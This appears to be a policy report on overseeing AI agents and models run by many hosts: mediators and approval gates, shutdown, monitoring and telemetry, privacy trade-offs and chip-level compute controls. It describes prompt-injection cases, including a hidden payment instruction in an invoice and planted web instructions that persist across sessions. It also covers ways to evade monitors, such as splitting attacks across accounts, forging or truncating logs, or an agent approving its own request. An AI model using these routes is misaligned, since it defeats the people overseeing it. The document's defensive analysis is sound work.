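Even a mediator that works perfectly will allow a harmful action that fits its rules. If an agent may answer customers, the mediator can check the address and the number of messages but not whether the price in the reply is correct. It can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might read a confidential contract it is allowed to read, then describe it in a message to a permitted contact. Stricter rules can catch some of these cases but also block more ordinary work. On hosts that support attestation, Microsoft would also have the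 mediator prove its own state, but this shows only that the approved rules are running.

### Approval and stopping

For actions with serious or irreversible consequences, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing a document, Microsoft requires an independent approval, an interlock (a device that physically or logically blocks the action) or a design that fails safely. By default, OpenClaw runs commands for a single trusted owner without approval, which its documentation describes as a deliberate choice for ease of use. MITRE found that the lack of approval extended to deleting files, using credentials and sending data out.

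The person who approves an action needs to see its actual details. A request that reads "pay the usual supplier" gives only the agent's description, so the mediator should display the account number and amount that will be used. The answer should come through a channel the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, an agent with access to the owner's chat app might approve its own request. An owner who gets a hundred requests a day will probably stop reading them, so the mediator should handle routine actions itself and request approval only for the few that matter.

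The owner should be able to shut down the virtual machine, cut its network connection and cancel its credentials from a different device, because typing "stop" in the chat works only if the agent reads the message and obeys it. After an attack, the owner should rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy, because removing a suspicious skill may not be enough. Unit 42 found skills that had set up scheduled tasks, which kept contacting the attackers after the owner deleted the skill. MITRE describes a demonstration in which a web page planted instructions that the agent would load again in later sessions.

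Trail of Bits' audit also showed that withdrawing a permission has to affect jobs already in progress. If a program checks permissions only when a job starts, a long job can continue for hours after the owner cancels its access. Credentials that expire after ten minutes limit this delay, if the issuing service stops renewing them.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs in a virtual machine under its own account, and can reach only its model provider, the invoice mailbox and the mediator. The mediator enforces most of the company's rules:

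| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read invoices and orders, and propose payments |
| What it may not do | Log in to the bank, add suppliers, or change bank details or limits |
| Who can receive money | Suppliers whose bank details an employee has confirmed by telephone |
| Payments without approval | Up to $1,000 per supplier and $5,000 in total in any 24 hours |
| Payments with approval | A further $40,000 in total in any 24 hours |
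| Limit set at the bank | $45,000 in any 24 hours, from an account used only for this purpose |

When an $800 invoice arrives from a listed supplier, the agent proposes the payment. The mediator confirms that the invoice matches an open order and is still unpaid, and that the payment fits both limits. The mediator then pays the supplier and records the transaction. A $6,000 invoice goes to an employee, who sees the original invoice, the order and the confirmed bank details before deciding whether to pay it.

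Now suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send $900 to a new account. The agent may propose the payment, but the mediator refuses it because the account is not on the list. To get any money, the attacker has to be a listed supplier or control a listed supplier's bank account.

The worst-case loss in a day depends on how much has gone wrong:

| What has gone wrong | Largest loss in 24 hours |
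|---|---|
| One listed supplier is dishonest and the agent follows its instructions | $1,000 |
| The agent makes as many wrong payments as the mediator allows | $5,000 |
| An employee also approves every request without checking | $45,000 |
| An attacker takes over the mediator | $45,000, to any account |

The bank's limit matters most in the last case, because the attacker controls every other rule. The company must therefore make sure the mediator's login cannot raise that limit.

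The amount an agent could lose through automatic payments depends more on the $5,000 total than on the $1,000 threshold. If the company lowered the threshold to $500, an employee would have to check more invoices, but an agent could still lose $5,000 by paying ten suppliers. If genuine small invoices usually come to $3,500 a day, the total leaves $1,500 to spare. At the end of a month they might reach $12,000, and $7,000 of that would have to wait for an employee.

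The $5,000 limit applies to any 24-hour period because, if it reset at midnight, the agent could pay out $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. Even with this rule, an agent that began making wrong payments at 6 p.m. on Friday could send $15,000 before staff returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. The company can prevent that by suspending automatic payments when nobody is at work.

The mediator would also pay a listed supplier $950 for goods that never arrived, since the invoice matches the order. The company would find out only when an employee compared payments with deliveries. If an employee did this comparison once a week, a dishonest supplier with enough open orders could take up to $7,000 between checks.

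## Monitoring AI systems across many hosts

The company in the invoice example can catch a dishonest supplier because it holds both the payment records and the delivery records. When a model runs on thousands of machines under many owners, the records that would reveal misuse are spread among those owners, some of whom keep none. Anyone monitoring the model then depends on what the owners report and what outsiders can observe without their help.

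### What a central provider sees

A company that runs inference for all of a model's users can see who is asking, what they ask, what the model answers, and how requests from different accounts resemble one another.

Accounts let the provider trace a suspicious request to a customer, check what else that customer has done and cut off access. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of four large providers and found that all of them identify callers and keep traceable logs. However, the account holder may not be the person making the requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse by people who had stolen a business customer's credentials.

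Providers screen prompts and outputs with separate classifiers, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes as standard for frontier models. Classifiers that read text add cost and delay. A cheaper kind reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one for Beam, their company's open-weight model. When set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in agents' transcripts. The general-purpose model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7 per cent at the same limit. Running the monitor on an extra graphics chip slowed the service by 0.6 per cent. The monitor works with two common programs for serving open models, so independent hosts could choose to use it too.

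Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for repeated near-copies of a request the system has already refused, and for sessions that shift suddenly from ordinary questions to running code or accessing sensitive data. Misuse is harder to detect when it involves several accounts. In one attack on thirty targets, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic uncovered the attack by combining evidence from separate sessions.

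*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard monitor, which examines one conversation at a time, caught attacks spread over several accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. The paper's alternative monitor scores every request for suspicion and groups similar requests from different accounts. Once a group has enough weak signals, a language model reads its requests together. This monitor caught the attacks about 30 per cent earlier and added almost no delay for 99 per cent of traffic.

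The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues' main tests included 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, but a large public service might have a million.

The developer loses these sources of evidence at different points as its model moves away from its own servers:

| Where inference runs | Accounts | Prompts and outputs | Patterns across users |
|---|---|---|---|
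| The developer's own service | Visible | Visible for as long as the logs last | Visible across the whole service |
| Closed weights in another company's cloud | Visible to the cloud company | Visible to the cloud company, which may share some with the developer | Visible to the cloud company, among its own customers |
| Closed weights on a customer's hardware | The developer knows the customer but not its individual users | Lost to the developer unless the customer reports them | Lost, except within one site |
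| Downloaded open weights | Lost | Lost to everyone except whoever runs the copy | Lost |
| One model split among many owners' machines | Lost, unless the network requires accounts | Visible to the machine that takes in the text | Lost, unless all requests enter at one point |

According to Amazon, one of its on-premises installations can still serve a whole group, such as a government's agencies. The group could then look for patterns among its own members.

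### A minimum record from each host

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published guidance in July 2026 on AI at the network edge, meaning models that run on or near the device that produces their data, such as a phone, a factory controller or a medical scanner. It advises security staff to define in advance what every device will report. Its recommendations amount to a minimum record with four parts:

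| Part | What the host reports | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Device state | Firmware version, log-ins, processor load, connections, errors | A new outbound connection or a burst of errors |
| Software and model fingerprints | Hashes of the firmware, programs and weights | A hash that changes without a planned update |
| Attestation results | Whether the last hardware check passed, and when | A failed check, or no check at the expected time |
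| Usage statistics | Number of inferences, response times, confidence levels, actions the system took by itself | A sudden change in the rate of use or the kind of output |

The centre recommends acting immediately on a failed integrity check and leaving minor anomalies for later review, so that alerts do not overwhelm staff. It also recommends a separate baseline for each class of device, because a thousand inferences an hour may be normal for a production-line camera but alarming for a hospital bedside monitor.

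The record does not need to include prompts, which makes it easier for owners to accept. It can reveal that someone has replaced the model or started using the machine at night, but it will not reveal that a user is asking for help with a weapon if the model is unaltered and the requests come at a normal pace.

This reporting, or telemetry, depends on the host's owner to install the software, keep it running and have someone read the results. A careless owner may not notice when the software stops working after an update. A dishonest owner can send accurate reports from an approved machine while running an altered copy of the model on another. Attestation makes the approved machine's reports harder to fake, but it does not cover the other machine.

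### Logs from hosts that go offline

Devices at the edge often lose their connection, so the Canadian guidance calls for logs that the host signs and stores, then forwards when the network returns. Storage is rarely an obstacle, because a record of 1 KB every minute adds up to about 43 MB in 30 days.

In a common design, the host numbers each log entry, includes a hash of the previous entry and signs the result. If someone later edits or deletes an entry in the middle of the log, the hashes no longer match and the receiver can see where the mismatch is.

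An owner who can access the signing key can write a complete false history and sign it, so a valid signature does not prove that the log is true. Deleting the end of a log is even easier, and a log that stops on Tuesday looks the same whether the power failed or the owner deleted Wednesday's entries. A careless owner can also lose evidence by letting the storage fill up, so that the device overwrites its oldest entries.

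Two additions make it harder for the owner to cheat. A security chip can hold the key so that the owner cannot copy it, although the owner may still be able to feed the chip false entries. The receiver can also save the latest hash each time the host connects, so that the owner cannot later change earlier entries without being detected.

Even accurate logs arrive late if a site is rarely online. If it connects once every 30 days, an alert is 15 days old on average when anyone outside sees it. The device therefore has to be able to isolate itself or switch to a safe mode without outside instructions, as the Canadian guidance also recommends.

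### Agent identifiers and the records of other services

An agent's actions usually reach beyond its host. When it sends mail, makes a payment or changes code on GitHub, the service involved can keep a record that the host's owner cannot alter. To use these records, an investigator needs to know which entries came from an agent, and from which one.

The Canadian guidance recommends that organisations give every AI system a unique identity with short-lived credentials, stop letting agents share people's accounts, and close machine accounts when they retire the device. For more sensitive systems, it suggests issuing credentials only to a device in a trusted state. With identities like these, a mail company could tell that 300 messages came from one hospital's scheduling agent, and the hospital could block that agent without locking out its staff.

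Identifiers are much less developed between organisations than within them. Ansari found that Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, and that Google also signs requests to use tools. These signatures let the provider detect tampering when the text comes back to it, but they do not let an outside service verify which model or agent sent a request. Ansari left "delegation chains", which would let others check whose authority an agent is acting on, out of the study because no provider in it offered them and at most one academic source supported them.

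Whoever hosts an AI agent can avoid having it identified by not using an identifier. For example, an OpenClaw agent that works through its owner's mailbox looks like the owner to the mail company. If services refused requests from unidentified agents, honest owners would register their agents, but dishonest owners would have a stronger reason to make theirs pass for people.

Outside records are still valuable for checking an agent's own log. If the agent's log lists 40 messages in a day and the mail company's log lists 43, something has used the account without going through the logged tools. For this check to work, the service must keep records and be willing to share them with the account's owner or with investigators who have legal authority. A careless owner never makes the comparison, and someone who wants to avoid it can spread the work over several services so that each one's records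 show only a harmless piece.

### Scanning the internet

Most of the available figures on exposed Ollama and OpenClaw machines come from scanning, which requires no cooperation from the host. A scanner sends a short request to every internet address on the port, or numbered channel, that a program normally uses. It checks whether the reply matches that program, and may then request the version and the list of models.

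The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A scanner that tries 100,000 a second can check one port on all of them in about 12 hours. The newer system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try one by one, so scanners have to target those likely to be in use.

An owner can hide a program from scans by closing the port, moving the program to another one, or requiring a password before it reveals anything. Careful owners do this for security and dishonest ones can do it in minutes, so scans mostly find programs run by careless owners. Decoy servers inflate the count. Even a perfect scan would show only that a model is present, not how people use it.

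Scans are better suited to tracking a fix, because a scanner that repeats the same test every week can measure how quickly exposed machines move to a safe version. The scanner should collect only information the server offers to anyone, since sending prompts to a stranger's model or opening its files may be illegal. The next step is usually to notify the machine's owner or internet provider, but the Conficker clean-up showed that people often ignore these messages.

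### Sharing incident reports

If three hospitals each noticed an agent contacting the same unfamiliar address, each might dismiss it as a fault, but an organisation that received all three reports could warn other hospitals. A useful report would list the model's fingerprint, the agent software and its version, the outside addresses involved, the times, and what the host did in response. Most of this is already in the minimum record, and the report can usually leave out the prompts.

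Several organisations, some of them competitors, have to cooperate for this to work. *Beyond Training* draws lessons from three industries that already manage it:

- Aviation keeps reporting separate from liability, and its investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators. Otherwise operators tend to suppress reports.
- Medicines regulators collect reports of side effects themselves after a drug goes on sale, so the process does not depend on the manufacturer.
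- Banks report suspicious transactions under thresholds that authorities revise over time, and countries coordinate because money can move to wherever nobody is looking.

Smaller hosts are unlikely to set up a separate AI team. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a European training text, suggests having an organisation's existing computer-security response team handle AI incidents.

A host won't report a problem if it never looked for one or wants to hide it. The reporting duties in California and New York apply to large developers, not to a hobbyist or a clinic that runs a downloaded model.

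### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari places many of these methods in a wider set of twenty mechanisms that operate while a model runs. Six monitor the model, seven verify that records or claims are trustworthy, and seven restrict what the model can do. Ansari judges that fifteen already have a commercial foundation in production, two could be ready in two to three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative.

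The top rating, "in production", requires only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, so a regulator may not be able to rely on the results. Reports of how a model performed in tests get this rating, for example, although no provider in the study signs them cryptographically.

Ansari therefore also rated every mechanism against four types of adversary, each at three levels of capability. These were the model's developer, its deployer (whoever runs it, which here corresponds to the host), a user, and someone who retrains it. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms Ansari considered adequate.

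| Adversary's capability | Against a hostile user | Against a hostile deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Three mechanisms were partly effective against a state-level deployer: hardware attestation, signed tool requests and rate limits. Seventeen others were inadequate, most of them because a state can run the model on its own machines, away from the platform that does the logging and filtering.

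These ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater independently repeated the readiness ratings for seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With so few items, changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody repeated the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries, including the finding about states, although the reasoning behind that finding is easy to follow and hard to dispute.

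The evidence is also narrow. Ansari searched the May 2026 documentation of AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by keyword and did not read it in full. At least one item is probably out of date, since OpenAI had scheduled the evaluation service that Ansari counted to close on 30 November. More importantly for distributed hosts, the readiness ratings do not cover consumer hardware or open-weight models that people run themselves. Most of the fifteen mechanisms in production are tools for a central provider, and probably far fewer would work on a stranger's computer.

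### Finding 100 harmful sessions among 100 million

Suppose people hold 100 million sessions a day with a model, and 100 of those sessions are seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 would be real.

A second, more careful check then examines every alert. It keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

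| What has happened | Harmful sessions caught | False alerts left |
|---|---|---|
| The first monitor has run on every session | 90 | About 100,000 |
| The second check has examined the alerts | 81 | About 1,000 |
| Both have run, but only 60 per cent of sessions report | About 49 | About 600 |

If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing everything the first monitor flags would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. The second check would reduce that to about 23, which makes the work feasible, but it would also discard nine harmful sessions. These figures assume that the second check keeps nine in ten true alerts. A second model that made the same mistakes as the first would add little. If it dismissed subtle alerts, it would discard the cases that matter most.

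A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also a strict target. Alfano and colleagues compared monitors at rates of up to 5 per cent, which would mean five million false alerts a day across these sessions. Raising a monitor's alert threshold doesn't always reduce false alerts enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors at a fixed limit on false alarms and allows for some that can't meet it at any setting. Many of the monitors it tests score each transcript from 1 to 10, and if too many harmless transcripts score 10, even the highest threshold produces too many false alarms.

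In the last row of the table, 40 harmful sessions never reach a monitor, so even a perfect monitor could catch no more than 60. The row also assumes, optimistically, that harmful sessions are as likely as harmless ones to run on hosts that report. People who plan harm have a reason to choose hosts that don't. If only 20 of the 100 harmful sessions ran on reporting hosts, the same two checks would catch about 16. Persuading or requiring more hosts to report would then help far more than improving the classifier.

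With 1,000 sessions a day and the same rates, a small host that monitors alone would get one false alert a day and have one harmful session about every 1,000 days. Its staff would dismiss roughly 1,000 false alerts for each harmful session, and would probably have stopped reading alerts by the time a real one came. Small hosts need a shared review service, or alerts limited to the few events that are nearly always serious, such as an unexplained change in the model's fingerprint.

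### The privacy objection

With the first monitor alone, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 innocent sessions a day to find 90 harmful ones. The innocent sessions could include medical questions, legal advice and unreleased software. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Ansari also considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need.

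InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 businesses had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, if they used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Amazon Bedrock. With earlier models, this data had stayed inside AWS. Security analysts at Securosis complained that AWS was no longer a neutral broker and now simply passed the data on.

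Anthropic argued that a provider cannot connect the parts of an attack if it checks each request and immediately discards it. Brown and colleagues' results support that argument but do not settle who should hold the data. The companies have since changed their positions on that question.

AWS now lists the sharing arrangement as a legacy mode. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Both approaches keep the content away from the developer, but if someone divides an attack between AWS and another cloud company, each company has only part of the evidence.

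Local processing keeps the content with the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce such a system in autumn 2026. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

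The difference matters when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because Anthropic's warnings would then go to the organisation responsible, while OpenAI's signal lets OpenAI act. However, OpenAI might restrict a customer because of a conversation that nobody at OpenAI has read, and the customer might have to reveal its content to appeal.

Customers also have to trust that the system works as described. When OpenAI announced its design in August, The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that the technical details were not public, so outsiders could not check it. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation can provide strong guarantees about how a system handles data. None of this helps with downloaded weights, because owners who do the processing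 locally are monitoring themselves.

Developers learn less from aggregated reports. In April 2026 AWS told customers that it might share anonymised classifier results with developers, but not prompts or outputs. A developer could use such figures to see that attempts to write malware had doubled since a new model came out, but not to identify who was responsible. The figures also can't be used for Brown and colleagues' method, which has to compare individual requests.

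Keeping logs for a limited time reduces how much a leak or a curious employee could expose, but slow attacks last longer than the retention period. A 30-day log never contains more than three steps by someone who takes one every two weeks, and if an incident is discovered after six weeks, the evidence has already been deleted. Storing only flagged sessions protects many more people, but it discards the requests that look harmless until someone compares them.

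How much monitoring is justified depends on what the model could do. For a small model that summarises messages, the minimum record is enough, without stored prompts. For a model that can write working attacks on software, storing 30 days of content is easier to justify, provided that the customer holds it, users know about it, and software runs both checks before anyone reads it. In the example above, people would then read about 1,000 innocent sessions a day out of 100 million.

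## Controlling access to chips and rented computing

A person who downloads an open-weight model and keeps no logs avoids every monitor that depends on the host's cooperation, but still needs a machine that can hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters usually needs a server with eight data-centre chips. Few people own such a server and many companies rent them out by the hour, so cloud companies, chip makers and governments have some chance to intervene even when the weights are public.

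*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating hardware, which is that computing power is easier to detect, restrict and measure than data or algorithms. Production is also concentrated, with only TSMC, Samsung and Intel making the most advanced processors in 2023.

These advantages help much more with training than with inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with about 300,000 in each of the largest data centres. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes about eight H100s. The world's stock would fill nearly two million eight-chip servers, far too many for anyone to inspect. Controlling hardware therefore does more to limit who trains large models and how many copies someone runs than to prevent a single copy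 from running.

### Four measures compared

Ansari rated twenty hardware measures on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They found that the vast majority of methods still needed years of research, though inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

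| Measure | Who would operate it | Ansari's rating | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies | Near-term | Customers disclose their owners and purposes, and some go elsewhere |
| Records of large workloads | Cloud companies, for a regulator | Deployable now, if customers do not disguise their work | Records can reveal commercial plans |
| Chip location checks | A chip maker or government agency | Near-term, in software | Owners reveal where their chips are |
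| Chips that run only approved work | The chip maker and whoever issues the licences | Needs research | The licence issuer can shut down other people's computers |

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Under this measure, a cloud company confirms who a large customer is, who owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank checks its customers. The company can also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

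One company can do this fairly easily. But a customer it turns away can rent smaller amounts of computing from several other companies, or go to a provider in another country. Ansari sees coordination between providers as the main difficulty. Resellers create another gap, because the cloud company may check the reseller and never learn who uses the machine.

Thresholds designed for training are also far too high to catch inference. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. An eight-chip server running an open-weight model nonstop for a month uses 5,760 chip-hours, about 1/1,200 as many. A threshold low enough to catch that server would also catch many ordinary businesses. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that none of the threshold rules examined attaches any duty to inference.

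Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the United States required identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports when those customers trained large models. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, and Ansari's April 2026 survey of existing rules names no federal replacement. Cloud companies can still check customers voluntarily and suspend accounts, as they routinely do. Suspending an account is useful when someone traces an attack to a rented machine.

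### Records of large workloads

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and network capacity they draw. The companies need these records for billing and fraud detection, so a regulator could request them without requiring any new technology. Each company's records cover only its own service, and do not include machines that customers own.

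Software can use such records to guess what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Even if all customers were honest, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other jobs would raise many false alarms. If 1,000 of 100,000 jobs were AI training, it would correctly flag 950 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 other jobs.

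A customer can also divide the work into smaller jobs. Ansari describes a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an older open model, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate, much smaller jobs. To notice this, providers would have to pool their records, which means sharing customer information with competitors or a government. Scher and Thiergart would also have a verifier re-run parts of a declared workload, but this needs a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets.

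None of these records shows what a model is being asked to do. A company that rents out a bare machine may see heavy use all night but be unable to tell whether the machine is running a translation service or searching for software flaws.

### Chip location checks

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, and in practice nearer, because signals travel more slowly in fibre. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested, so the method needs several servers and repeated attempts.

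Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. NVIDIA's H100 already has protected hardware that could sign the replies. The weak point is the chip's key, and Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts it can reply from another location. The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments extracted similar keys from server processors.

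The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on chips to stop smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it was still a bill on 13 November 2026, one of three chip security bills being considered for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

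The bill may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and "periodic" audits, and give it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected. The objection is sound, but unannounced audits could address it.

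The quoted requirement covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Location checks also establish only where a chip is, and a chip at an approved location can run any model its owner has downloaded.

### Chips that run only approved work

The most ambitious proposals put the control inside the chip. In one design, thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit disables part of the chip until a new signed licence arrives. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. In a gentler version, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

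Another design adds a separate processor, housed in a tamper-resistant case, that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The processor could count operations, confirm which program is running and destroy its keys if someone opens the case. Ansari considers it easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but it becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

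Neither design is close to use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread by 2032 to 2034. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Ansari argues that the protection does not need to be perfect, because even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. That argument holds for training but not for inference, because an attacker who defeats the protection on eight chips can run a large model indefinitely.

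The meaning of "approved work" is also unclear for an open-weight model. A chip that accepted only models with listed fingerprints would block harmless retraining unless new fingerprints were constantly added. The chip cannot easily distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because both use the same kinds of arithmetic.

The political problems may be even greater. Whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers, and most of the firms that could build such a system answer to a few governments. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Ansari also warns that governments could abuse the system to suppress research and large AI companies could use it to keep out competitors.

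### Training one model on many owners' machines

All four measures are easier to apply when the chips are in one place. Training has usually required that because the chips update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

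Researchers have found two ways around this. In the first, every participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains it separately for a while. The participants then exchange compressed summaries of how their weights have changed, average them, and all resume training from the averaged result. This greatly reduces traffic, but each participant needs enough memory for the whole model.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. Anyone could join, and a program scored each update by testing whether it improved the model, leaving out updates that appeared to come from careless or dishonest participants. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU,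 a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

The second method splits the model's layers among the machines, so a participant can contribute a single chip. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz of the company Macrocosmos describes a test with 16 groups of layers and three machines per group. Compression cut each transfer between machines from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB, and training ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one data centre.

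The amount of computation in a training run is roughly six operations per parameter per token, which allows a comparison:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Participants' hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s |
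| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s in five US data centres |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of these models but was trained with by far the least computation. Macrocosmos stopped the training after about two days because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. The 40-day training run of Pluralis-8B, described in *Agora* (2026), comes closest to training by volunteers at home. A later 13-billion-parameter run, listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, was a systems test on only 62.4 billion tokens.

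Covenant-72B is therefore the largest documented distributed training run by computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, about 140 times Covenant-72B's total. Covenant's published settings imply that 20 contributors process about 186,000 tokens a second. At that pace, the network would need about 26 years to match the computation used to train GPT-5, which is no longer a frontier model.

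### Running one model across many machines

Inference is easier to distribute when each machine can hold the whole model, because the machines then hardly need to communicate. In INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated practice answers for reinforcement learning, using four times as much computing as the training itself.

If no machine can hold the whole model, every token has to pass through all the machines in turn before work on the next token can start. With 16 machines and 50 milliseconds for each hand-off, a token takes at least 0.8 seconds and a 500-token answer takes nearly seven minutes. An agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning would need over four hours. More bandwidth barely helps, because the data for one token is only about 16 KB in a model as wide as Covenant-72B, and most of the wait comes from the distance between machines.

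The machines can work on different users' requests at the same time, so the network's total output may be fairly high even though each user waits. Such a network suits overnight jobs such as sorting documents much better than an agent that has to react to events.

### Does this defeat hardware control?

The scholar Mueller, whom Ansari presents as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling every networked computer. This argument can blur two possible developments that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates. Large companies may link several of their own sites, or communities may train over the internet with nobody in charge. Training across a company's own sites is still visible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches such a run across a dozen sites drawing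 10 gigawatts in total, which would be hard to hide. Only community training removes the single owner whom a regulator could order to stop.

Rahman modelled a well-funded developer that tries to avoid regulation by keeping each group of chips below a strict registration limit. The hardware would cost a few million dollars for a run of 10²⁴ operations, tens of millions at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and billions at California's 10²⁶. These figures are projections from smaller experiments, though the training run for Covenant-72B used much more compression in its updates than Rahman assumed.

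The main proposed response is for regulators to track chips instead of looking for data centres, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Participants in Covenant-72B could be anywhere, but they still needed expensive data-centre chips. Rahman suggests registering groups of chips by total memory as well as speed, and recommends financial investigation and protection for whistleblowers. Keeping a training run secret is harder than distributing it. Covenant-72B did not test whether a similar run could stay hidden, because it recruited at least 70 participants and coordinated them on a public blockchain.

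Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data freely with each other, but the group could send out only enough data for answers to users, which is too little for training updates. By design, the limit does not stop inference. Compression weakens it, and Ansari reports growing doubts about the limit's long-term value.

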